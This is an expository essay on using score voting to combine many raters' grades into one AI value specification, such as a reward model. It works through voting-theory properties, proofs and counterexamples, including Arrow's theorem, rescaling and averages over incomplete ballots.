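# Score Voting as a Rule for Combining Many People's Grades into One AI Value Specification

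## Graded judgements, value specifications and score voting

In score voting, each member of a group gives every option a number on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest total wins. Most of what scholars know about it comes from the study of elections, but AI developers now face a similar problem. A developer deciding how a language model (a program that answers requests in ordinary text) should behave can show people some candidate behaviours and ask them to rate each one, say from 0 to 10. People will give different numbers, so someone has to choose a rule for combining them into a single target. Averaging is the obvious rule, and it resembles score voting, whose properties mathematicians have worked out in some detail.

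A *rater* is a person whose judgements are pooled. An *option* is one candidate behaviour, response or rule that raters judge, and a *grade* is the number one rater gives one option. The goal is a *value specification*, the single thing a developer trains or tests a model against.

### What the target looks like

A value specification can be a written document, such as the list of principles a developer writes in Constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the list is then used. The model drafts an answer and revises it to fit a principle from the list. A second model then uses some of the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices become training data. People's grades can be used at the start to decide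 which principles go on the list.

A value specification can also be a set of weighted criteria. The developer scores each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy and even-handedness, and adds up the weighted scores. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a version in which people rate how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The system learns a separate rating for each principle, then learns how to combine them. This version therefore pools ratings both across people and across principles.

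The most common form is a scoring function, which in practice is a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to give any AI response a number. Developers then train the AI to produce responses that score higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer fits a function that predicts these picks. Numerical grades are one of several other formats, so the comparison with score voting is most direct where developers collect grades. The three forms also overlap. In Constitutional AI, the second model's choices are used to train a reward model, so the written document shapes that reward model.

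### Five raters and three answers

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot which side is right in a political dispute. The chatbot could give a verdict (answer P), set out both sides and say where the evidence is stronger (answer Q), or decline to discuss the dispute (answer R). Five raters grade all three answers from 0 to 10.

| | P (verdict) | Q (both sides, with evidence) | R (declines) |
|---|---|---|---|
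| Each of three raters | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Each of two raters | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 42 | 26 |
| Average | 6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

Q wins on the total. Yet three of the five raters prefer P to Q, and the same three prefer P to R.

The differences between raters in the table can be read as measurement error. On this reading, each answer has some true quality, raters perceive it with small errors, and averaging cancels the errors out. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the founders of voting theory, gave the classic version of this idea in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states his jury theorem for jurors who each have the same independent chance, better than random, of getting a factual question right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

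The grades for Q could plausibly be noisy estimates of one shared value, since no two differ by more than a point. The grades for P can't be explained this way. If the developer hired a thousand more raters with the same opinions in the same proportions, the average for P would stay at 6. The developer would know that average very precisely, but still no rater would think P deserves a 6. The raters want different things from a chatbot, and the developer can't learn from more data how much weight to give each rater's wishes.

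Condorcet also showed that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even when every individual ranks the options consistently. If the cycle reflects people's real opinions, more polling won't remove it.

Halpern and colleagues make the same point about reward models. Standard training treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of a shared truth, and this has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. When raters really do disagree, fitting one reward model in effect settles the conflict between them, and the fitting procedure hides how. Real data will contain both error and real disagreement. Some raters misread the question or get tired, and a developer who sees a 0 next to a 10 cannot always tell whether the raters disagree or one of them made a mistake.

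If pooling settles a conflict, the choice of rule can change which option wins. On the five ballots above, adding up the grades selects Q, while counting first choices selects P. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each put a different option first.

### Score voting, totals and averages

Rater i gives option x the grade gᵢ(x). The *total* of x is the sum of gᵢ(x) over the raters who graded x, and the *average* is that sum divided by their number. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) defines the winner as the option with the highest total, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses the highest average. Both rules rank the options in the same order if every rater submits a *complete ballot*, meaning a grade for every option, because every total is then divided by the same number.

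A *blank* is an option that a rater did not grade, by choice or because nobody showed it to them. Most entries in large AI datasets are blank. When there are blanks, the two definitions of score voting, by average and by total, can give different winners. An option that two raters graded 10 has a higher average than one that five raters graded 5, but a lower total (20 against 25). Elections that allow blanks therefore need a rule for them. Some count a blank as the lowest grade, and others leave it out of the average and require a minimum number of grades before an option can win.

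Score voting has several other names, most commonly "range voting". Macé's *Voting with evaluations* (2018) uses "range voting" only when the scale contains every number from 0 to 1, and "evaluative voting" when the set of grades is finite. Hillinger's *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005) calls the whole family "utilitarian voting". Approval voting has the smallest scale in the family, with only the grades 0 and 1. *Deepest Voting* (2021) observes that its collective grade is also the mean.

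### The properties at issue

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the collective order of two options, P and Q, depend only on what raters say about those two, and not on whether a third option, R, is on the list. Many familiar rules fail this requirement. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant by plurality, the rule under which the option with the most first choices wins. The Chinese restaurant beats the Indian one with 52% of the votes. But if the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26 and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%, although nobody has changed their mind about the food.

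In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general when people rank three or more options. Any rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking prevails whatever the others want. Grades fall outside the theorem because they carry more information than rankings. *Deepest Voting* restates independence for grades as the condition that an option's collective grade stays the same if the grades people give it stay the same, which averaging satisfies.

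*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* also credits score voting with independence, but adds that its good record on such criteria is "subject to interpretation". The qualification matters because independence assumes that grades stay fixed, and people may grade the same options differently when the list changes. Under *absolute grading* they don't, because they judge each option by a standard that doesn't depend on the list. Under *relative grading* they stretch their grades to fit the list, so that the best option gets the top grade and the worst gets the bottom one. Three raters who gave Q an 8 while R was on the list might give it a 0 once R is removed and Q is the worst option left.

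*Monotonicity* means that raising an option's grade can never make it lose. Score voting has this property, but some rules in national use violate it, and the violation is known as the less-is-more paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with plurality followed by a runoff between the top two, the system France uses to elect its president. In the example, seventeen voters rank A, B and C. First choices split 6 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so A meets B in the runoff and wins by 11 to 6. If two of B's supporters move A up to first place, B drops to 4 first choices and misses the runoff. A then faces C instead and loses by 9 to 8.

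The *participation criterion* requires that adding a rater who prefers A to B never changes the winner from A to B. Runoffs fail this criterion too. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, C wins when eleven voters take part, but B would have won if two voters who prefer B to C had stayed at home. Score voting meets the participation criterion and the related *consistency* criterion, which requires that if two separate groups both choose A, the two groups pooled choose A as well. These criteria matter in practice because a developer may collect grades in batches or recruit extra raters from a group it has neglected, and it would be awkward if the extra raters' honest grades moved the result against them.

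Score voting fails the *Condorcet criterion*, which many people expect a voting rule to satisfy. The criterion requires a rule to choose the *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in head-to-head comparison, whenever there is one. In the chatbot case, P is the Condorcet winner, by three to two against each rival, but Q wins under score voting. Three raters grade Q 2 points lower than P and two grade it 9 points higher, so Q's total is 12 points higher. Whether this counts as a fault depends largely on whether a point from one rater means the same as a point from another, and theorists have argued about the criterion itself since the eighteenth century.

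### From Venice to reward models

Histories of score voting often start in Venice, although the Venetian system only loosely resembles it. From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, Venetian oligarchs chose their head of state, the Doge, in ten rounds that alternated votes with drawing lots. Molinari (2018) describes these rounds in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*. In the last one, 41 electors voted and the winner needed 25 approvals. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, explain that the electors approved or disapproved of each candidate, could approve any number of them, and voted again if nobody reached the minimum. Venice therefore used two grades and a threshold, which makes its system more an ancestor of approval voting than of scoring on a 0-to-10 scale.

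The Venetian system for electing the doge also raised suspicions of tactical voting. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an underdog, got 17 approvals in the ninth ballot of the final round and 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted in the earlier ballots, drawn others towards Foscari as the alternative, and then switched to him themselves.

Albert Heckscher, a Danish lawyer, came much closer to the modern rule. In a dissertation accepted at the University of Copenhagen in 1892, he proposed what he called the immanent method, in which each voter assigns every alternative a number between −1 and +1. The idea long had little following. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, used the same interval and declared the alternative with the largest sum of votes the winner. He also offered theorems meant to show that the rule is the best of a broad class.

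Governments still rarely use long grading scales, but some political parties have. The Green Party of Utah has elected officers on a scale from 0 to 9. The Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party has ranked its parliamentary candidates by average grade from 0 to 10, leaving out anyone who averaged below 5. Averaging grades is also common outside politics, in film ratings, customer surveys and gymnastics judging, though most people who use it there would not call it voting.

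Researchers were rather late to apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual judgements, to AI alignment. Some scattered papers came earlier, including one from 2023 that applied Arrow's theorem to training on human feedback. Conitzer and colleagues made the broad case for using the theory in a paper that drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They argued that developers were already making collective choices about whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the replies, but were doing so ad hoc despite the field's decades of results on such questions.

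In a June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues report that the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons behaves, under idealised conditions, like the *Borda rule*, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option points for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Developers who treated this fitting as estimation were therefore in effect using a voting rule.

The survey also identifies two ways in which alignment differs from an election. First, the data are sparse. A model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, and a small group of raters judges only a few of them. The fitted function has to extend those judgements to ungraded responses, untested requests and people who were never asked. Second, training continues after the grades are combined. It pushes the model towards whatever the function scores highly, and a reward model with good aggregation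 properties need not produce a model whose behaviour has them. Raters may also exaggerate, as voters do. The guarantees of score voting assume a short list of options, complete ballots and a winner determined directly by the totals, so it is unclear which of them still hold in an AI pipeline.

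## What adding up complete ballots guarantees: the proofs

Score voting is easiest to analyse when every rater has graded every option and the developer adds up the grades. Each of its main properties can then be proved in a line or two of algebra. Let uᵢ(x) be the grade that rater i gives option x (written gᵢ(x) earlier, but most of the literature uses u), and let S(x) be the sum of x's grades from all n raters.

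### Five short proofs

The proofs rest on the fact that the gap between two totals is the sum of the gaps on the individual ballots:

S(x) − S(y) = [u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + [uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)]

No third option appears on the right-hand side, which proves independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the chatbot case, Q leads P by 42 to 30. As long as the grades for P and Q stay the same, Q would still lead by 12 if the raters changed every grade they gave R or the developer removed R from the list. Because totals are ordinary numbers, the collective order can't cycle the way majority preferences can.

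Score voting is also monotonic. If a rater raises the grade of x by d points, S(x) goes up by d and the other totals don't change, so x can't fall behind an option it was leading.

For the participation criterion, suppose A is ahead of B and a new rater grades A above B. The new rater adds the positive amount u(A) − u(B) to A's lead, so B can't overtake A. The new rater may lift a third option C past A into first place, but only by grading C above A. Ties aside, a rater who grades honestly therefore never gets a winner they grade lower than the one that would have won without them.

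Consistency, often called reinforcement, concerns two separate groups, with totals S₁ and S₂. If A has the highest total in both, then S₁(A) + S₂(A) is at least as large as S₁(y) + S₂(y) for any other option y, so A also wins when the developer pools the groups. Many respectable rules lack this property. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has it, even with only three candidates.

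The last property is immunity to duplicates. If every rater grades an option and its exact copy the same, the two get equal totals, and the copy doesn't change any other total. In the restaurant example, 52 people might give the Chinese restaurant 10 and the Indian one 0, while 48 do the reverse, so the Chinese restaurant wins by 520 to 480. If its two floors are listed as separate options, the totals are 520, 520 and 480, and the group still eats Chinese food. Near-copies are almost as harmless, because if no rater's grades for two options differ by more than half a point, their averages can't either.

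Immunity to duplicates is useful for grading a language model's output, since the model can produce any number of paraphrases of one answer. The Borda rule lacks this immunity, and ordinary reward-model fitting resembles Borda under idealised conditions. If three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins under Borda by 3 points to 2. If we then add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B, the first three raters each give A 2 points and B 1, the other two each give B 2 points and A none, and B wins by 7 to 6.

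### Why Arrow's theorem does not apply

Score voting satisfies independence, respects unanimity and has no dictator, a combination that Arrow proved impossible for rankings. It must therefore break some other assumption of his theorem.

Score voting breaks one part of Arrow's own version of independence. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, split that version into two conditions. The first, proved above, is that the collective order of x and y depends only on the numbers people give x and y. The second, which score voting breaks, is that only the order of each person's numbers matters, so the collective order stays the same if someone replaces their numbers with any others in the same order.

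Score voting fails the second condition. In the chatbot case, two raters gave P, Q and R the grades 0, 9 and 10. If they had given 0, 1 and 10 instead, they would still have ranked R first, Q second and P last, so a rule that used only rankings would have to pick the same winner. Under score voting, Q's total would drop from 42 to 26 and P would win with 30. The winner would change because score voting takes into account the two raters' much stronger dislike of Q, which their rankings don't show.

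The economist Amartya Sen concluded in 1970 that such numbers help only if they can be compared between people. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a theorem that makes this precise. It assumes that each rater's numbers have a private zero and unit, as if each person had built their own thermometer. The rule must therefore give the same collective order when rater i's numbers change from uᵢ to aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, for any aᵢ and any positive bᵢ. If the rule must also handle every possible set of numbers, satisfy independence and respect unanimity, then one person is a dictator whose strict preference always prevails, just as in Arrow's theorem for rankings.

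The last step of the proof shows why. d'Aspremont and Gevers first establish that any such rule must follow a weighted sum of people's numbers, apart from ties. Suppose one person prefers x, everyone else prefers y, and x wins on the weighted sum. Because each person's units are arbitrary, x must still win if everyone else's numbers are multiplied by a thousand or a million. But larger multipliers increase the weighted opposition to x without limit, so x can always win only if everyone else has a weight of zero.

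### What a total needs raters to share

Score voting therefore needs something to be comparable between raters, but it doesn't need everything. Let each rater have a private zero aᵢ while all of them share a unit b. The total for x becomes (a₁ + … + aₙ) + b·S(x). The bracket is the same for every option, so the order of the options doesn't change. A lenient rater who adds 2 points to everything has no effect on who wins, and neither does a harsh one who takes 2 points off. (This depends on complete ballots, because a lenient rater who grades only some of the options helps those options.)

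The winner can change when raters use private units. Suppose the two raters who gave 0, 9 and 10 are cautious and express the same opinions between 4 and 6. They now give 4 to P, 5.8 to Q and 6 to R. The totals become 38 for P, 35.6 for Q and 18 for R, so P wins. These raters use a fifth of the range they used before, so they have a fifth of their former influence on every comparison.

Other rules need other comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers classify rules by how far one can change the numbers without changing the result.

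| Rule | What must mean the same for everyone | Change that leaves the result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | A difference between two grades | uᵢ becomes aᵢ + b·uᵢ |
| Highest minimum grade | The level of a grade | All raters' grades go through one increasing function |
| Highest product of positive grades | The zero point | uᵢ becomes bᵢ·uᵢ |
| Majority comparison of pairs | Nothing | Each rater's grades go through a separate increasing function |

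The first row also works in reverse. Once independence has reduced the problem to comparing lists of grades, adding up is the only rule that treats raters alike, respects unanimity and ignores private zeros. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a neat proof, which they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. It begins by showing that two options with equal totals must tie. Because the rule treats raters alike, one may sort each option's grades into ascending order. Because private zeros don't matter, one may subtract the same amount from a rater's grades for both options. Here are the two moves applied to an option x with grades 1, 5 and 6 and an option y with three 4s:

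| Move | Grades for x | Grades for y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 5, 6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Subtract the smaller number in each position from both | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Subtract again | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The lists are now identical, so x and y tie. If x had the higher total, we could lower all its grades by the same amount until the totals matched. The lowered version would tie with y, and unanimity ranks the original x above the lowered version, so x ranks above y.

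Whether real raters share a unit is an empirical question that evidence on how people use rating scales can help answer. Pivato (2013) partly answers Sen's worry in *Statistical utilitarianism*. He shows that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, we can often estimate accurately which option has the highest total utility, even from very noisy data on how one person's utility compares with another's. If people's private units vary at random, independently of what they want, the distortions tend to cancel. They won't cancel if the people on one side of a question also grade more cautiously, as in the example of the two cautious raters.

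One could also treat the grades as votes, not measurements. Everyone's points then count the same because the rules give everyone the same ballot. d'Aspremont and Gevers similarly distinguish political decisions, where a procedure has to accept people's preferences as they are and can't rule out manipulation, from the judgements of an observer trying to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. In favour of the voting reading, Macé points out that utilities can be any size but a fixed scale has a top and a bottom, so no single voter can get their way by writing down an enormous number. A developer who defends the total as a fair count of votes doesn't have to show that raters share a unit, but can't then claim that Q, with 42 points, satisfies the raters more than P does with 30.

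### Which conditions single out score voting

All five proofs would still hold if the developer cubed every grade before adding, because a higher grade has a higher cube. Yet in the chatbot case the cubes add up to 3,000 for P and 2,994 for Q, so P wins. The properties in the first part of this section don't determine whether to add grades or cubes. Theorists have looked for further conditions that only plain addition meets.

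Macé does this in two steps for a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and at least three raters. The first step uses four conditions on how a rule ranks lists of grades:

- swapping the raters' names makes no difference;
- an option goes ahead of another if at least one rater grades it higher and none grades it lower;
- small changes in grades never cause a sudden jump in the order;
- a rater who gives two options the same grade has no influence on their order, whether that grade is high or low.

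He proves that the rules meeting all four conditions are exactly those that convert each grade into a value, using the same increasing function for everyone, and add up the values. The result depends mostly on the last condition, *separability*. Rules based on the median grade fail it because an indifferent rater's grades can change which of the other raters' grades is the median.

Macé also shows how to recover the hidden values from the way a rule orders options. The method assigns the value 0 to the bottom grade and 1 to the top grade. It then finds the grade z for which an option graded z by two raters ties with an option that gets the bottom grade from one rater and the top grade from the other. The value of z must be one half. Repeating the search on each half gives the quarters, then the eighths, and continuity determines the rest. On a 0-to-10 scale, z is 5 for plain addition and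 about 7.9 for a rule that adds the cubes of the grades.

The second step rules out adding cubes by imposing two further conditions. The first is that a tie must remain a tie when every grade shrinks by the same factor. Adding cubes meets this condition. The grades 3, 4 and 5 tie with 6, 0 and 0, since 27 + 64 + 125 = 216, and they still tie if we halve all six grades. The second condition is that a tie must remain a tie when the scale is turned upside down, so that each grade is subtracted from 10 and a 3 becomes a 7. Adding cubes fails this condition, because the flipped grades are 7, 6 and 5 against 4, 10 and 10, and their cubes add up to 684 and 2,064. Plain addition meets both conditions, and Macé proves that no other rule satisfies all six.

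Real scales usually have a finite number of grades. With three grades or fewer, separability, the second condition on the list and treating raters alike together still force the rule to add up values. With four grades they don't, and Macé gives a counterexample with two raters. His theorem for finite scales instead uses a condition called *compensation*: if one rater moves an option up a step and another moves it down a step, its position doesn't change. Any two sets of grades with the same total can be turned into each other through such paired moves, so they must tie. If the totals differ, one can raise grades in the lower set until the totals match, and the second condition on the list then puts the option with the higher original total ahead.

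*A general scoring rule* (Gaertner and Xu, 2012) reaches a similar result for voters who sort candidates into ranked categories. It uses a monotonicity condition and a multi-stage cancellation property, which Macé says has the same role as compensation in his theorem. *An Axiomatization of Range Voting with Qualitative Judgement* (Zhao, 2021) singles out the average itself, not just the order it produces. Its distinctive condition is that when two groups of equal size lie equally far on opposite sides of the midpoint, the pooled grade is the midpoint. A second condition, that adding the same amount to every grade doesn't change the order, lets Zhao extend this to grades that aren't balanced around the midpoint.

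These theorems give a developer less support than they may seem to. Compensation comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, and one rater's step as equal to another's. Someone who thinks a 0 signals a serious objection that another rater's slight enthusiasm can't offset will reject compensation for the same reason they would reject adding up.

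Another group of theorems starts from consistency, a condition that doesn't involve steps. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, proved that a voting rule must be a scoring rule, one in which each ballot assigns points to the options, if it is consistent, treats all options alike, and lets a group that is copied often enough outweigh a fixed group of other voters. Unlike earlier proofs, his didn't assume that voters submit rankings. Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, found that among rules that satisfy a form of equal treatment of options, the consistent ones are exactly the scoring rules, if scores can be more abstract than ordinary numbers.

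Plurality, approval voting and the Borda rule are all scoring rules, so consistency justifies adding scores but doesn't determine which scores to add. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, narrows the choice with two new conditions. The first keeps the scale bounded by ruling out "minority overrides", which *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a page on an advocacy site, describes as cases where a single voter can always change the outcome. The second requires the most expressive rule, meaning one whose ballots include all those of the other rules and give the same results on them. This favours a full scale over the two grades of approval voting. Even then, as Macé notes, the result identifies score voting only up to an equivalence that covers all the rules that add values, including the one that adds cubes.

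### Harsanyi's argument from lotteries

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a rule for adding people's utilities from assumptions about how people and society rank lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that society's ranking follows the same principles. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, and that people's preferences vary enough for one person to prefer one lottery to another while everyone else is indifferent. He proved that society's ranking must then match a weighted sum of individual utilities.

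This holds because if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, its utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Society's utility and the individual utilities are all linear in mixtures of lotteries, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant.

Sen objected to reading this theorem as a proof of utilitarianism. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report his point, the weights depend on the particular set of utility functions one starts with, so the theorem shows only how to write down society's ranking in a given case. It doesn't establish a single rule that applies the same weights whatever people want. The weights might also be zero or negative. Stronger assumptions, including equal treatment of individuals, yield equal weights, but someone still has to choose the scale for each person's utility before adding. If two people have identical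 preferences and the analyst writes one person's utilities on a scale twice as long, that person counts for twice as much, and Harsanyi's framework provides no way to determine which scale is right.

A developer's data also differs from what the theorem assumes. A grade of 7 out of 10 is an expected utility in Harsanyi's sense only if the rater would be indifferent between the graded answer and a lottery with a 70% chance of their top-graded answer and a 30% chance of their bottom-graded one. Raters asked for an ordinary grade aren't making that comparison.

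The economist Peter Diamond questioned the assumptions about society in 1967. If a benefit can go to only one of two identical twins, a society that adds up expected utilities is indifferent between giving it to the first twin and tossing a coin, because the expected total is the same. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### When the grades depend on the list

The proof of independence assumes that the grades for x and y stay fixed when the rest of the list changes. Relative graders don't keep those grades fixed, as this example with three such graders shows.

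| | Only X and Y on the list | Z added |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two raters | X 10, Y 0 | X 10, Y 9, Z 0 |
| Third rater | X 0, Y 10 | X 0, Y 10, Z 5 |
| Totals | X 20, Y 10 | X 20, Y 28, Z 5 |

X wins at first, but adding Z makes Y the winner, although Z gets only 5 points. No rater has changed their mind about X and Y. The first two think Y is nearly as good as X, but they gave Y a 0 when there were only two options because they stretched their grades to fill the scale. The rule compares X and Y using only the grades for those two options, but the raters' grades depended on whether Z was included. If the first two had used an absolute standard, they would have given X 10 and Y 9 from the beginning, and Y would have won by 28 to 20 with or without Z.

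Such reversals must occur for some sets of preferences. When there are only two options, every relative grader who prefers one gives it 10 and the other 0, so score voting becomes a majority vote. Suppose three such raters form a Condorcet cycle: the first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Whichever option wins when all three are listed, two of the three raters prefer a particular other option to it. If the developer removes the remaining option, the one those two raters prefer wins by 20 to 10.

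Relative grading weakens the other properties less. On a fixed list, each rater's stretched ballot is still a set of numbers to add, so participation and consistency still hold. Exact duplicates also remain harmless, because a copy doesn't change a rater's highest or lowest grade.

A developer who rescales the grades can also make the choice between X and Y depend on Z, even when raters grade absolutely and their own grades for X and Y don't depend on Z. One common method sets each rater's lowest grade to 0 and highest to 10 and moves the rest in proportion, to cancel out differences between timid and bold raters. In the example above, with only X and Y on the list, this turns the first two raters' 10 and 9 into 10 and 0, and X wins by 20 to 10. With Z on the list, rescaling changes nothing because their grades already run from 0 to 10, and Y wins by 28 to 20.

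Dividing each rater's grades by their spread, usually the standard deviation, does more harm. It can produce the less-is-more paradox, as in this case with two raters:

| | X | Y | Z | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Second rater | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4.32 |
| Total after division | 2.45 | 2.31 | 1.69 | |

X wins. If the first rater raises X's grade from 2 to 10, that rater's standard deviation increases to 4.50, X's total falls to 2.22, and Y wins with 2.31. Y also wins if the developer keeps the original grades but lists X twice, because each copy of X gets 2.41 and Y gets 2.43. Lowest-to-highest rescaling avoids both failures, though raising X's grade can still change the order of Y and Z.

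A different rescaling formula would not restore independence. Rescaling is meant to make each rater's private zero and unit irrelevant, and the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers shows that a rule that ignores both, satisfies independence and respects unanimity must have a dictator. A developer who doesn't trust raters to share a unit can rescale their grades, but has to give up independence.

Some theorists think this is a good exchange. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave its main defence in 1999. They kept Harsanyi's lotteries and replaced independence with a weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for every individual, and removing such an option must not affect the order of the rest.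 An exact duplicate is redundant, but Z in the example isn't, because the first two raters consider it far worse than any mixture of X and Y, so the weaker condition permits the reversal. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with equal treatment of individuals, respect for unanimity, indifference to private zeros and units, and some more technical conditions. Dhillon alone had published a similar theorem in 1998, but *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* notes that Börgers and Choo have since found her proof incorrect, although the result might still be true.

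The argument for relative utilitarianism is that it gives everyone the same range of influence without anyone having to judge whose feelings are stronger. But this means it can't distinguish a timid rater from one who doesn't much care. If a rater gives three answers 5, 5 and 6, rescaling turns those grades into 0, 0 and 10, the same as for someone who loves the third answer and hates the others. Macé doubts that rescaling is appropriate for voting. He accepts it for utilities that have no common scale, but voters who fill in the same ballot already share one.

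Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst could change the order of the top options. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this objection is much weaker if the list always includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. If the best imaginable outcome is always included too, both ends of every rater's scale are fixed, and a rescaled grade no longer depends on what else is on the list. Zhao builds the same idea into the ballot by defining 0 as the worst option the voter could imagine and 1 as the best. The final result then satisfies independence, as long as raters grade by those definitions and not by the options in front of them.

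## Averages over incomplete ballots: the counterexamples

When every ballot is complete and the developer adds up the grades, a rater who prefers A to B always adds to A's lead. This isn't guaranteed when the developer averages grades over incomplete ballots, because the averages can have different denominators. If three raters have graded A and thirty have graded B, one more ballot can move A's average much further than B's.

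Suppose an option has n grades with an average of m, and a new rater gives it g. Its total rises by g, but its average changes by (g − m)/(n + 1). A grade below the average lowers the average, and lowers it more when there are few other grades. This problem didn't arise in Smith's original definition of range voting, which required every voter to score every candidate. Advocates who later allowed blanks had to decide how to count them.

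### Where the properties fail

Averaging over incomplete ballots violates participation, meaning that a rater can make their preferred option lose by submitting a ballot. Suppose A has two grades of 9 and B has twenty grades that average 8. A new rater who prefers A gives A 5 and B 4. A's average falls from 9 to about 7.67, while B's falls from 8 to about 7.81, so B now wins.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
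| Before | 18/2 = 9 | 160/20 = 8 |
| After | 23/3 = 7.67 | 164/21 = 7.81 |

B now wins because the new rater's grades lowered A's average by 1.33 and B's by only 0.19. This rater would have preferred the result of not voting at all, or of grading B and leaving A blank.

A voter can also make their preferred option lose by giving both options high grades. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a page that mostly argues for averages over medians, gives an example. A has grades of 9 and 0, and B has six 5s, so B leads with an average of 5 to A's 4.5. A new voter who prefers B gives it 9 and gives A 8. B's average rises to 39/7 = 5.57, but A's rises to 17/3 = 5.67, so A wins.

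The formula also shows that a ballot can't end A's lead over B if it grades A at or above A's current average and B at or below B's. A rater who gives A 10 and B 0 always meets this condition, so exaggerating protects raters from a risk that moderate, honest grades carry. The failure also requires A and B to have different numbers of grades. If they have the same number, their averages rank them in the same order as their totals, and the proof of participation applies again.

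Consistency fails through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when someone pools the groups.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Group one | one grade of 9 | nine grades of 8 |
| Group two | nine grades of 3 | one grade of 2 |
| Pooled average | 36/10 = 3.6 | 74/10 = 7.4 |

A leads in both groups but loses badly overall, because most of A's grades came from the harsh group and most of B's from the lenient one. If each group has ten people and each person graded one option, all twenty could prefer A to B by one point. On complete ballots, A would then average 6 and B 5. So the pooled average can reverse a unanimous preference. A developer could accidentally cause this by testing a new answer mainly on a new batch of stricter raters.

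Comparisons have a similar problem. Chebotarev and Shamis point out in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* that when some comparisons are missing, a simple score of wins and losses is no longer a good index because it ignores how many comparisons each option had and how strong its opponents were.

Monotonicity still holds for grades that raters have already given, because raising one increases the sum and leaves the denominator unchanged. Replacing a blank with a grade also increases the denominator, so it can lower the average. In the earlier example, A has two 9s and B averages 8 from twenty raters. If one of those twenty, who had left A blank, now gives A a 5, A's average drops to 7.67 and A loses to B. Even a high grade can have this effect. If B averaged 8.8, a new grade of 8 for A would lower A's average to 8.67, and A would again lose.

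Independence holds in a narrow sense, because on ballots that raters have already filled in, an option's average depends only on its own grades. But a longer list can change which options each rater grades. Suppose four raters each have time to grade two options. They give X the grades 8, 8, 4 and 4, and Y the grades 5, 5, 6 and 6, so X leads by 6 to 5.5. Then the developer adds Z, and the two raters who had given X an 8 skip it and grade Y and Z instead. X's average falls to 4 and Y wins, although nobody has changed their opinion of either. Using totals instead of averages gives the same reversal, because X's total falls from 24 to 8 while Y's stays at 22.

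### Blanks that the designer assigns

How much these failures matter depends on why grades are missing. *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) distinguishes between voters who had no right to grade a candidate, voters who cast an explicit blank, and voters who ignored the question. The designer controls the first kind of blank and can assign it at random.

One of their examples is LaPrimaire.org, which chose a citizen candidate for the 2017 French presidential election. The organisers asked each voter to grade only five of the twelve finalists, drawn at random, so that people would take the time to compare them carefully. Each finalist received between 4,372 and 4,513 grades. The voters graded in words, from "Excellent" to "Insufficient", and the organisers used a rule based on medians, but random assignment also works for averages, because the average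 over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average that complete ballots would have given. On a scale from 0 to 10, its standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true average) is at most 0.08 with 4,372 raters. With five raters drawn at random from a large population, it can reach 2.2.

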